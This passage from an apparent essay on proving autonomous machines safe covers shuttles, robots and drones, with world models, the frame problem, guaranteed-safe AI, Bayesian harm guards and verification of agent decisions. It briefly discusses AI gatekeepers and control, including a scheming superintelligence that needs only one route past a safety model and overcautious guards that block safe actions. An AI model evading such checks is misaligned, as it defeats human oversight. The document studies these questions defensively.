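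Predicting what someone will do next would also require the current state of their brain, because a wiring map records which cells connect but not which are active. Princeton University (2025) describes a map of mouse cortex that includes some of both. Researchers recorded activity in the tissue while the mouse watched short video clips, and afterwards mapped the same cubic millimetre. The Allen Institute counts more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses in it, but activity was recorded in only some of the neurons. Google Research has since announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain, but says that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". The main obstacle for the shuttle is that mapping at this resolution requires slicing up dead tissue, while the shuttle would need the state of a living pedestrian's brain within a fraction of a second.

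### People, parts and the meaning of "harm"

Nobody can simulate a pedestrian neuron by neuron, so modellers describe behaviour directly. In 1995 Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár treated walkers as particles that "social forces" push towards their destinations and away from one another. Their model reproduces the lanes that form when two crowds meet in a corridor, but it can't predict whether a given person will step off the kerb. The prediction software in self-driving cars is trained on recorded traffic and typically outputs several possible paths for each person over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. Neither kind of model is complete in Jilk's sense, and harm may depend on one person doing something that no recording contains. A proof can also use a set of possible movements instead of a prediction.

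Other machines can be hard to model too, even though they run on code that someone wrote. A carmaker doesn't usually publish its driving software, and may replace it overnight. If the other car uses a trained neural network, even having the code may not help much.

The model must also include the machine's own parts. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* draws the agent's outermost boundary where sensor signals become data and where commands leave the computer. Everything outside that boundary is physics, including the shuttle's own motor. Engineers know this part of the model best, because manufacturers test brakes and cameras on benches and publish tolerances for them. Wear is harder to model. Brake pads thin, lenses get scratched, and a light knock can turn a sensor by a degree. A proof needs the worst condition a part will reach before someone replaces it, so the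 model has to include the maintenance schedule and whether the operator keeps to it.

A complete model would also have to define the words used in the specification. Jilk considers a machine with the rule "never kill a human" and assumes that it can always recognise humans. Its designers still have to define killing. They could list methods, such as weapons and poisons, but the list would never be complete, and a machine that gained something from a death could find a method that wasn't on it. They could instead forbid the machine to be "the cause of a human's death", but then they would have to define "cause".

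Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a mathematical definition of an actual cause in the early 2000s, and Halpern revised it in 2015. Roughly, an event counts as a cause if the outcome would have been different without it, with certain other facts held fixed. What counts as a cause depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a shuttle brakes for a dog, and a cyclist behind it swerves into the path of a lorry and is killed. If the model includes the shuttle's braking but not the cyclist's following distance, the braking counts as a cause of the death and the cyclist's tailgating can't. Adding the following distance to the model allows both to count as causes. The definition doesn't settle which variables belong in the model, or how much blame each cause deserves.

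### What an action leaves unchanged

Jilk touches on the last item only by quoting Miles Brundage on a combat version of the "frame problem". Brundage means that it is hard for a weapon to determine which features of a situation matter, such as whether a building is a church or a hospital. The original frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the narrower problem of stating in logic what an action does not change without listing each non-effect.

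The designers of a hospital robot that carries vials of medicine might write that the robot is holding a vial after it grasps it, and that a door is open after the robot opens it. If the robot grasps a vial and then opens a door, any person would say it is still holding the vial, but nothing the designers wrote implies this. They could add that opening a door doesn't make the robot let go, along with similar statements for every other action and property. With 20 actions and 50 properties, there are 1,000 pairs to consider, and in most of them the action doesn't change the property.

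Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 how to manage with one statement per property, which he called a successor-state axiom. For holding, it is

Holding(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = grasp(x) ∨ ( Holding(x, s) ∧ a ≠ release(x) )

Here s is a situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in s. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that the robot is holding x after an action if and only if either the action was grasping x, or the robot was already holding x and the action was not releasing x.

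If a is "open the door", the part before ∨ is false, because opening the door is not grasping the vial. The part after ∨ is true, because the robot was already holding the vial and opening the door is not releasing it. The robot is therefore still holding the vial. The same axiom covers the other actions, so 50 axioms replace up to 1,000 statements.

The saving comes from "exactly if", which Reiter could write as ↔ only by assuming that the axiom lists every way in which the robot can come to hold something or stop holding it. Suppose the vial is wet and slips out when the robot pushes against the door. The axiom omits this cause, so it still implies, falsely, that the robot is holding the vial. A designer can add an exception for wet vials, but a nurse may also take the vial out of the gripper, which calls for another exception and a list of things that nurses do. Reiter's method, which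 the title of his paper calls "a simple solution (sometimes)", is a compact way to use a complete list of causes but doesn't help the designer find one.

Two related problems make the list longer. One is the ramification problem, which is how to account for indirect effects. When the robot drives to another ward, the vial and the medicine inside it move too. If the medicine has to stay cold, a slow trip may spoil it. The axiom for "the medicine is still good" therefore has to include driving, even though driving seems unrelated to medicine.

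The qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs to succeed. The robot can grasp a vial if the vial is within reach, the gripper has power, the vial hasn't frozen to the tray, nobody has glued it down, and so on. The standard example is a car that won't start because someone has put a potato in the exhaust pipe. Jackson's remark about unlimited exceptions to statements about the physical world describes the same difficulty from an engineer's point of view.

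Robot planners usually avoid long lists by assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions, and that it works unless something is known to prevent it. These defaults are sensible for deciding what to do next, but a new fact can overturn a conclusion drawn from them, whereas no added premise can overturn the conclusion of a deduction such as W, S ⊢ R. A proof that relies on defaults therefore has to state them as domain assumptions, which someone then has to check.

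A physical simulation avoids the frame problem only for the variables it includes. It recalculates those at every step, so no one has to state which ones stay the same, but a simulator that leaves out temperature can't show the medicine getting warm.

### A model inside the world it describes

Beyond these practical obstacles, the physicist David Wolpert proved a limit that would remain even with perfect laws, perfect data and an infinitely fast computer. *Physical limits of inference* (2008) defines an inference device as any physical system that someone can set up with a question and that ends in one of two states, "yes" or "no". The definition covers observing the present, remembering the past and predicting the future. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value of the quantity, some setup guarantees that the device ends in "yes" exactly when the quantity has that value.

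Wolpert's theorem is that every such device has at least one quantity it can't infer. The proof uses a quantity defined as the opposite of the device's own answer. When the device is asked whether that quantity is "yes", answering "yes" makes it "no" and answering "no" makes it "yes", so either answer is wrong.

Something similar can happen in a street. Suppose a lamp on the shuttle's roof lights up when the computer predicts that a certain teenager will step into the lane, and the teenager decides to step out if the lamp is dark and stay put if it is lit. Whatever the computer predicts will be false, and a more detailed model of the teenager won't help, because the teenager reacts to the lamp.

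Wolpert also proved that two devices can't each infer the other's answer if people can set them up independently. For example, two driverless cars at a narrow bridge can't both always predict whether the other will go. Someone could set up the first to answer "yes" exactly when the second answers "yes", and the second to answer "yes" exactly when the first answers "no". If both were right, their answers would have to be both the same and different. Cars at a real bridge avoid this by following a rule about who goes first, so neither has to predict the other perfectly.

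These theorems rule out a machine that can answer every question about a world it belongs to, but they allow a correct answer to any particular question that doesn't involve the machine's own answers. The shuttle's stopping distance is such a question, and an engineer can calculate it before the shuttle runs. The calculation stays correct whatever the teenager does, as long as it allows for both stepping out and staying put.

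### What a narrow requirement removes

The model can omit much of this list if the residents go back to asking only that the shuttle never hit a pedestrian. The proof then needs a minimum deceleration but no particle physics. Someone still has to know whether there is ice on the street, without having to compute the freezing point of water. The relevant state includes only the shuttle's speed, its distance from anyone in the lane and the condition of the road. The model can leave out pedestrians' brains because a limit on walking speed applies whatever a person is thinking. The specification still has to define contact, but it no longer uses the words "harm" and "cause".

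The model still has to include the sensor and the brakes, including wear, and assumptions about where people enter the lane and how fast they walk. The frame problem also remains in a smaller form, because the proof assumes that nothing weakens the brakes or hides a person from the sensor except what the model allows for. This assumption covers a handful of quantities for the 2.5 seconds of a stop, whereas "never harm anyone" would need a similar assumption about everything that could ever follow from the shuttle's actions.

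## The case for incomplete models that err on the side of caution

The shuttle's proof uses limits where a complete model would need predictions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* turns this into a general method for AI systems. Its examples include household robots and self-driving cars. Sanjit Seshia, one of its 17 authors, had warned seven years earlier that over-approximations would raise too many false alarms in city traffic.

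### World model, safety specification and verifier

The method adds three components to the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI against both and produces a guarantee, which may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model corresponds to W, and the safety specification is usually closer to R than to S.

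The paper states that the world model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world", and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI operates. But its definition also requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. The model must therefore be complete in a narrow sense, leaving out nothing that could affect the requirement, so on this point the paper is closer to Jilk's position than the quotation suggests.

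The paper calls for conservative over-approximation wherever feasible, and a cautious limit can cover an effect without describing it. For example, the limit "full braking slows the shuttle by at least 5 metres per second, every second" covers wet leaves, gravel and half-worn pads, including combinations nobody has considered, as long as none of them reduces the braking below that limit.

For self-driving cars, the paper proposes a world model made up of scenarios that would each describe the car's own parts, the people and objects around it, the road layout, the time of day and the weather. Experts would write some of these descriptions and machines would learn others from data. In situations the scenarios don't cover, a backup controller would follow a shorter list of rules that depends on weaker assumptions.

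### Six levels of world model

The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if someone succeeded in building them:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data.
- Level 1: the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test it by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed.
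- Level 3: the model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: the model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
- Level 5: there is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Level 5 is less impressive for a vehicle than its rank suggests. No proof can show that the shuttle avoids pedestrians in every possible world, because in some of them brakes don't work. Only a rule about the machine's own signals, such as "start braking within half a second of a 'near' reading", can hold in every world, and even that assumes the computer works. A Level 5 guarantee for the shuttle would therefore be verification, not validation.

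The paper places models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft and car controllers, at Level 4 or 5. Level 3 seems fairer, because the shuttle's four assumptions are written by hand and easy to audit, but nobody has derived them from the laws of physics.

A single system can mix levels. The paper suggests very rigorous models for sensors and weaker ones for the machine's dealings with people.

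### When a coarse model is sound

Level 4 depends on the idea of a sound abstraction. Suppose f describes how the real system changes in one step, a assigns each real state to one or more coarse states, and g describes how the coarse states change in one step. The abstraction is sound if

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

which here reads from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step and someone then looks up the resulting coarse state. On the right, someone looks up the coarse state first and then takes a coarse step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything the left-hand side can produce.

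Suppose one second of full braking reduces the shuttle's speed by between 5 and 8 metres per second. The coarse model has only three states: stopped, slow (up to 5 metres per second) and fast (above 5 and up to 10). In this model, a fast shuttle becomes slow or stops after one second of full braking, and a slow shuttle stops.

A shuttle travelling at 7 metres per second is fast. If braking reduces its speed by 6 metres per second, to 1, it becomes slow, which the coarse rule allows. The rule also allows the result for every other speed and permitted deceleration, so the abstraction is sound. A rule that a fast shuttle always becomes slow would be unsound, because a shuttle travelling at 6 metres per second can come to a complete stop within the second.

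The coarse model also lets a shuttle doing 10 stop in one second, which is impossible because the brakes can reduce its speed by at most 8 in that time. This does no harm to the proof that a braking shuttle always stops within two seconds. The proof applies the rules twice and uses three states to cover infinitely many speeds.

On ice, braking slows a shuttle by only 2 metres per second each second, so one travelling at 10 metres per second is still fast a second later. The coarse rule excludes this outcome, so the proof no longer applies. The figures of 5 and 8 came from a test track, whereas at Level 4 the function f would have to be physics itself. The paper concedes that the computation would be immense and instead proposes building up in stages, as physicists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

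### People as sets of possible behaviours

People are the hardest part of a street to model. The paper doubts that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and notes that such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. It recommends a nondeterministic model that gives each person a set of possible behaviours, with a verifier that checks every behaviour in the set.

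The formal definition allows sets and probabilities in the same model. For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Suppose the shuttle's sensor misses one person in 10,000, and a person it has missed may either jump clear or stay put. Engineers can measure the sensor's failure rate, so the model gives it a probability. Nobody knows how many people jump, so the model includes jumping and staying as a set of possibilities, without assigning a probability to either. The chance of a collision is zero if the person jumps and 1 in 10,000 if they stay, so the verifier can guarantee only that it is at most 1 in 10,000, whatever people do.

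A cautious model can rule out actions that are safe, as with the circle that made the shuttle brake for people in their gardens. The framework doesn't determine how large the set of possible behaviors should be. Rules for following distance, for instance, shrink it by assuming that the car ahead brakes no harder than a stated limit.

### Proofs from physics upward

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed a more ambitious version a year earlier, with guarantees that would hold even against an AI much cleverer than its designers. It argues that no intelligence can do what is provably impossible, and that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program and a proof that the program obeys its specification, and people would have to understand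 only the specification and the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro extend this from software to machines. Their examples of provably compliant hardware include a lock that opens only for the right key and an aircraft that won't fly into buildings. Larger systems would consist of smaller ones, each with its own proof, down to chips, motors and sensors whose proofs rest on physics. The shuttle's brake unit, for example, would come with a proof of its minimum braking force under stated conditions.

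Their list of unsolved problems includes much of what a robot would need. They observe that a computation can approximate any physical system, but someone still has to bound the error of the approximation and translate it into limits on behaviour. Sensors need a formal theory of reliability, since an attacker can alter the video from a camera. A device that disables itself when someone tampers with it is harder to take over, but an attacker can also use this to switch it off at will.

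They also argue that proof is the only reliable route to safety. Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is fair for a finite computer, whose states someone could in principle list. For a physical machine, however, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms are too weak. If nobody has written down an assumption about the shuttle's brakes, no proof shows that it stops. The axioms then allow a world in which it doesn't, but the real brakes may work well.

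*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a different objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers with Sean Carroll's argument that the laws behind everyday life are already known. It proposes adding a rule to the specification that the system must never enter conditions where those laws are untested. This seems sufficient for a shuttle on a street. The paper concedes that physical laws alone are not enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

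### Whether the world is too complex

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough, if only because of chaos. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has three replies, and the most concrete is that a model can include its own unreliability. Suppose the verifier proves that the system stays safe for n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system stays safe in the real world with probability at least

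(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the shuttle's computer takes ten steps a second, it takes 36,000 in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for an hour is 0.999999 to the power of 36,000, or about 96.5 per cent. Over an eight-hour day it falls to about 75 per cent. To cut the risk to one in a million per hour, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 billion.

These are lower limits, and the true values may be much better. The formula treats every error in the model as a disaster, although most errors hurt nobody. It also treats errors at different steps as independent, although in practice they cluster. Suppose a street is icy for one whole hour in every 1,000, and the model is wrong throughout that hour but right the rest of the time. The model is wrong at one step in 1,000, so the formula puts the chance of an error-free hour at practically zero, but 999 hours out of 1,000 are free of errors.

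The paper offers the formula only as a very simple example and doesn't explain where ε would come from. It could come from testing. If a model makes no errors in N independent steps, then by a standard rule of thumb ε is below 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that ε is below one in a million would therefore take 3 million error-free steps, or about 83 hours of driving. Showing that it is small enough for a risk of one in a million per hour would take 3 million error-free hours.

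A great advantage of testing is that it counts errors from every cause, including causes nobody has listed. This partly answers the best version of Jilk's argument, that certainty about the brakes requires a complete list of what could weaken them. But clustering makes the test results too optimistic, even though it made the formula too pessimistic. If all 83 hours fell in dry weeks, for example, we would learn nothing from them about ice.

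The paper also suggests guaranteeing a system only for a short period and then checking it again. A single stop takes 25 steps, and the guarantee for those steps is 99.9975 per cent. Rechecking alone doesn't make an hour any safer, because the hour still contains 36,000 steps, but it helps if each check brings new information, such as an updated measurement of the road's grip.

Another reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can do that, the world must be predictable enough for someone to build a good model of it. This argument has little bearing on vehicles, since a car can kill someone without any plan. It is also weaker than it looks for a scheming superintelligence, because an attacker needs to find only one route that works and can correct course along the way, while the safety model has to cover every route in advance.

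The paper also replies that the objection applies to every method. Any strategy for safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The paper gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without trouble. That record is good evidence only while conditions stay the same, and they would change if other drivers became more aggressive around driverless cars.

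This is correct, and it is a reason to write assumptions down. But the paper adds that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure a specification, presumably nobody can ensure the specification. That is true if "ensure" means "prove". People also rely on things that have worked for a long time under the same conditions, as Brian Cantwell Smith observed, and doing so requires different beliefs than a proof does.

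The history of bridge building gives the paper some support. The paper reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that the rate is now below 0.4 per cent per decade, and it attributes the improvement to better theory. Better steel and inspection presumably helped too. The theory is incomplete but cautious, with generous margins for whatever it leaves out.

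### Bounding harm when nobody knows the right theory

So far the engineers have had one model and some confidence in it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start with many theories and don't know which is correct. They compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, one of whom is right. A vote could go wrong if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true probability of harm cannot be higher than that.

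Listening to every member would make action impossible, because someone can always imagine a disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore drop theories that the evidence has made implausible. Each theory begins with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it as data arrive. The guard lists the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The result is that

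true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory the guard has kept

and this holds at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ multiplied by the prior probability of the true theory.

Suppose the shuttle has three theories about the street, and the following figures after a morning of normal stops:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm at full speed |
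|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| Wet | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Icy | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Averaging over the theories gives a chance of harm of about 0.002, which is about 90 times too low if the street is icy. With α at 0.05, the guard drops the icy theory and does even worse, with a limit of 0.001. But if ice had a prior probability of 0.1 and the designers want 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. At 0.004, the guard keeps all three theories, so the limit rises to 0.2 and the guard forbids full speed.

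Nobody knows which theory is true, so the designers have to set α for the least likely theory they want to cover. For a theory with a prior of one in a million, α must be below 5 in 100 million. The guard then keeps many far-fetched theories, and some of them will predict harm from almost any action.

Bengio and colleagues saw this in a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever's average payout depended on a hidden pattern, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. The guard had 1,024 equally likely patterns to consider, so 95 per cent confidence would require an α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls, a guard with α close to zero rejected almost every pull, which prevented most explosions but also most of the reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did roughly as well as averaging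 over the theories, a method that carries no guarantee.

Another version applies to data drawn independently under fixed conditions. It uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, and its limit holds once there are enough data. The theorem doesn't specify how much is enough, and a robot's data are not independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

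Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero. If a driver has spilled oil on the street and none of the shuttle's theories allows for oil, the guarantee doesn't apply. This is a milder form of Jilk's demand for completeness, because engineers no longer need to know which model is right but must still include it in their list. Bengio and colleagues recognise this, and describe it as an open problem how to derive limits from partial theories, much as people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong. The exact calculation is also too slow for realistic sets of theories, so they would need fast approximations and a way to allow for errors in them.

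A subtler difficulty is that the data may not record harms correctly. Suppose the shuttle uses a bumper sensor to count collisions. The theories "a collision happened" and "the bumper recorded a collision" predict the same data until the sensor fails. After that, the data will fit the second theory better, even though it is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping α small, so that both theories stay on the list, and counting any interference with the recording as a harm in itself.

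### Guards that can refuse to act

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a nonprofit to which Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the worry behind the work, that systems trained to imitate people and optimise outcomes may become goal-directed without anyone noticing. LawZero wants to build a predictor with no goals and use it to guard other systems.

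*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out the mathematics. People decide what counts as harm and can describe it in ordinary language. The predictor considers several interpretations of that description so that the guard can be cautious about all of them. The guard withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with staying silent. For example, an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 raises the log-odds by about 0.69. A second threshold limits the total increase over a sequence of answers.

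A system that answers questions can default to silence, but a moving vehicle has no equivalent. If a guard rejects every command for a shuttle travelling at 10 metres per second, the shuttle still has to do something, and stopping on a railway crossing could be worse than driving on. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) raises the same concern about language models. A guard that blocks every unsafe output may still create risk by blocking safe outputs too.

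That paper also proves that a guard for a language model can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. Jilk's filter had to meet the same condition. A cautious guard avoids this condition by also blocking some permitted outputs, so a vehicle's designers must make sure that the guard always leaves at least one safe action available.

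### Learned models that a verifier can analyse

People can write a model of a level street by hand, but not of a busy warehouse that changes from week to week. Machines can learn such models from data, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. It suggests having language models write world models as readable programs, which experts could audit.

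Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that a robot learn a model that a verifier can analyse, together with an estimate of how far the model departs from reality. The robot would update this estimate as it works. Delgrange's example is a package-delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but forklifts also use that route and the robot has never met one there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

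This is a promising answer to the demand for a complete list of hazards, because nobody has to anticipate forklifts. It is enough that the robot has little data from the shortcut. Such an estimate could also supply the missing ε, at least for places where the robot has plenty of data, but it would not help with the first forklift ever to enter the main corridor.

If something blocks a corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a program, a verifier would look for faults in it, and the language model would revise it. The robot would change its behavior only if the change is an improvement under every model that fits the data. This requirement resembles the cautious committee.

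Delgrange presents this as a research agenda. Existing methods that accept only certified improvements need a lot of data and work mainly in small environments. Current estimates of a model's error are conservative, and often assume that the robot has already explored everywhere or that its data won't change in character.

### ARIA's programme

Since mid-2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has run a programme called Safeguarded AI, which is based on the guaranteed-safe approach. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help persuade governments that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

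ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had focused on cyber-physical control, in which software governs a physical process such as a power grid or a vehicle. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview with Dalrymple, announced that the programme would now build a wider toolkit that also covers software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

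Dalrymple said every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models would probably soon have the same abilities. He chose information technology because results come faster there, and he thought AI would change society too soon for slower work to matter.

In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann repeats the point about AI progress and adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools. Cybersecurity comes first, partly because an American military programme had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack, even aboard a helicopter.

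The change doesn't refute the approach, because none of these reasons is that the physical world proved too hard to model. But it also doesn't provide the demonstration that Zac Hatfield-Dodds had asked for. A firewall handles packets of data, so modeling it takes almost no physics, and even complete success there would be weak evidence that the approach works on streets.

The plan still includes physical systems. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, lists transport, medical devices and robots in human environments among possible applications. A typical design would combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate covering the combination.

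Some of these certificates would be neural networks. A certificate in this sense is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies that the system is safe. For the shuttle, once it is braking for someone standing still, a person can write one by hand:

B = v²/2a − d

Here v is the speed, a is the minimum deceleration and d is the distance to the person. B is negative as long as the shuttle can stop in time. Under full braking, the stopping distance v²/2a shrinks at least as fast as d, so B never rises. A shuttle that starts with B below zero therefore never reaches the person. If the machine is too complicated for anyone to find such a formula, AI would train a network to serve as B, and a small trusted program would check the network, though the check would still depend on a.

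Ammann leaves open how quickly the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, and whether the programme will invite another round of applications in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year.

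## The case for verifying decisions and monitoring assumptions

The guaranteed-safe approach needs a world model that covers everything relevant to the requirement. A more modest approach is to prove properties only of the machine's decisions. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue that nobody can model the real world precisely enough to be certain what an action will do. They propose proving instead that a machine never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. Other methods are needed to check whether its beliefs are true and whether its motors carry out its choices.

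### Checking choices instead of outcomes

The approach suits machines with a layered design. In the top layer, a program called a rational agent makes the major choices, such as where to go and when to give up. Control software in the middle layer handles continuous tasks such as steering, and the bottom layer consists of the sensors and motors. Fisher and colleagues recommend formal proof for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control software, and real-world tests for the hardware.

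Their agents follow the belief-desire-intention model. An agent's beliefs are statements in its memory about itself and its surroundings, and they may be false. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The program consists of rules. For example, if the goal is to eat and the agent believes it has money but no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats.

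Such an agent rarely uses exact sensor values. Its inputs are mostly yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery has fallen below a threshold, so a computer can try every combination of them.

One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system, executes the robot's actual code. Whenever the code asks for sensor information, the checker splits the run in two. In one branch the robot detects a survivor, and in the other it doesn't. The checker follows both branches, splits them again at the next request, and tests in every run whether

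G ( B can_leave → ( B found ∨ B area_empty ) )

G means "always" and B means "the agent believes that". If the robot believes it can leave, it must believe either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If any run breaks this rule, the checker returns that run as a counterexample.

The robot may still leave behind a survivor whom its sensors can't detect under the rubble. That doesn't contradict the proof, because the robot believed the area was empty. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes the general step as replacing G ¬bad with G B ¬bad, so the proof covers what the agent believes about bad events, not the events themselves.

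Checks like this find mistakes. Fisher and colleagues also tested a satellite that has to return to its path after a broken fuel line pushes it off course. They tried and failed to prove that it would eventually get back, partly because a request to move elsewhere during the repair could leave it trying to reach two places at once.

### Whether good intentions are enough

Jilk agrees that nobody can predict consequences with certainty, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* he imagines a machine with a component that can only output "good" or "bad". Its designers could easily prove that the component always chooses "good", but the rest of the machine would determine what happened. He grants that the agents of Fisher and colleagues are not as empty as this, but objects that the proofs leave out how the machine interprets what it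 senses and how it carries out its choices, which he considers the hard part.

Suppose the shuttle's agent has Jilk's rule "never kill a human" and believes that fast collisions kill people, but has no beliefs about ambulances. It could park across a hospital entrance, and a model checker would confirm that it never intended to kill anyone.

British airspace rules require two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. In one proof, Fisher and colleagues showed that if an unmanned aircraft's agent believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right. An aircraft that was actually turning left would satisfy this property as long as its agent believed its direction was to the right.

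Fisher and colleagues reply that it matters whether a machine causes harm by accident or deliberately. We generally consider people safe if they are competent, use the information they have and choose the safest option they can see. When regulators certify aircraft, they similarly assume that pilots will act to keep the aircraft safe. This has to remain an assumption for human pilots, but engineers can examine an agent's intentions in detail. If the shuttle hit someone, and engineers had proved that its agent always orders braking when it believes a person is ahead, investigators would know to look at the sensors and brakes.

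This is a good reason to do the proof, especially where an agent replaces a human operator. But it doesn't answer Jilk, because an agent can avoid guilt through ignorance. Fisher and colleagues require that

B ( φ → F bad ) → ¬ I φ

which means that if the agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it doesn't intend φ. An agent with no beliefs about pedestrians meets this condition however many it hits. Courts deal with similar behaviour in people by asking what they should have known. Fisher and colleagues recognise the problem, and list the accuracy of the agent's beliefs as a second analysis that someone has to carry out, but their article covers only the choices. In terms of W, S ⊢ R, they show that the agent meets a specification S, and leave W to others.

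### Adding the environment to the proof

To prove anything about outcomes, engineers have to put some of W back. They could build a detailed model of the environment, but Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, write a list of assumptions in temporal logic instead. The checker then tests whether

assumptions → property

holds in every run. They also include the code that turns measurements into symbols, such as a battery level into "ok", "low" or "critical". This moves the edge of the proof closer to the physical world, because the assumptions can now mention distances and altitudes.

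Their example is a drone that inspects pylons. One property is that whenever the drone is on the ground, it is at its landing site. The proof needs assumptions about what the drone's actions do, including

G ( ( altitude > 0 ∧ next altitude = 0 ) → land )

In words, the assumption is that the drone reaches the ground only while carrying out a landing command. This rules out crashes, which is easy to miss. If a motor fails and the drone falls into a field, the proof no longer applies. A detailed environment model could contain the same assumption without anyone noticing, but here it is written in one line that a reviewer can question.

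Dinh and Holvoet found some of their assumptions by running the checker without them. It returned counterexamples within seconds, including failures they hadn't thought of while designing the drone.

This could have helped with the Warsaw accident. Suppose engineers had given a checker one variable for whether the aircraft was on the ground and others for the strut and wheel signals, with no assumption connecting them. The checker would have returned a run in which the aircraft had landed but neither signal showed it. To complete the proof, the engineers would have had to write down the missing assumption, and someone might have asked whether it held on a wet runway. However, a checker can only combine variables that somebody has included, so it can't find a failure caused by oil on the road if the model has no variable that oil could affect.

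Someone also has to check whether the assumptions are true. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents software that turns one description of the environment into both a model for the proof and a runtime monitor. The monitor checks whether the real environment matches the description.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a cruise-control agent with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. Without assumptions, the checker had to try all 16 combinations at every step. Proving a property about braking when conditions become unsafe took 12 minutes 7 seconds and 7,378 states. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and that the car reaches the speed limit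 only after the driver has accelerated. This reduced the proof to 4 minutes 33 seconds and 2,947 states.

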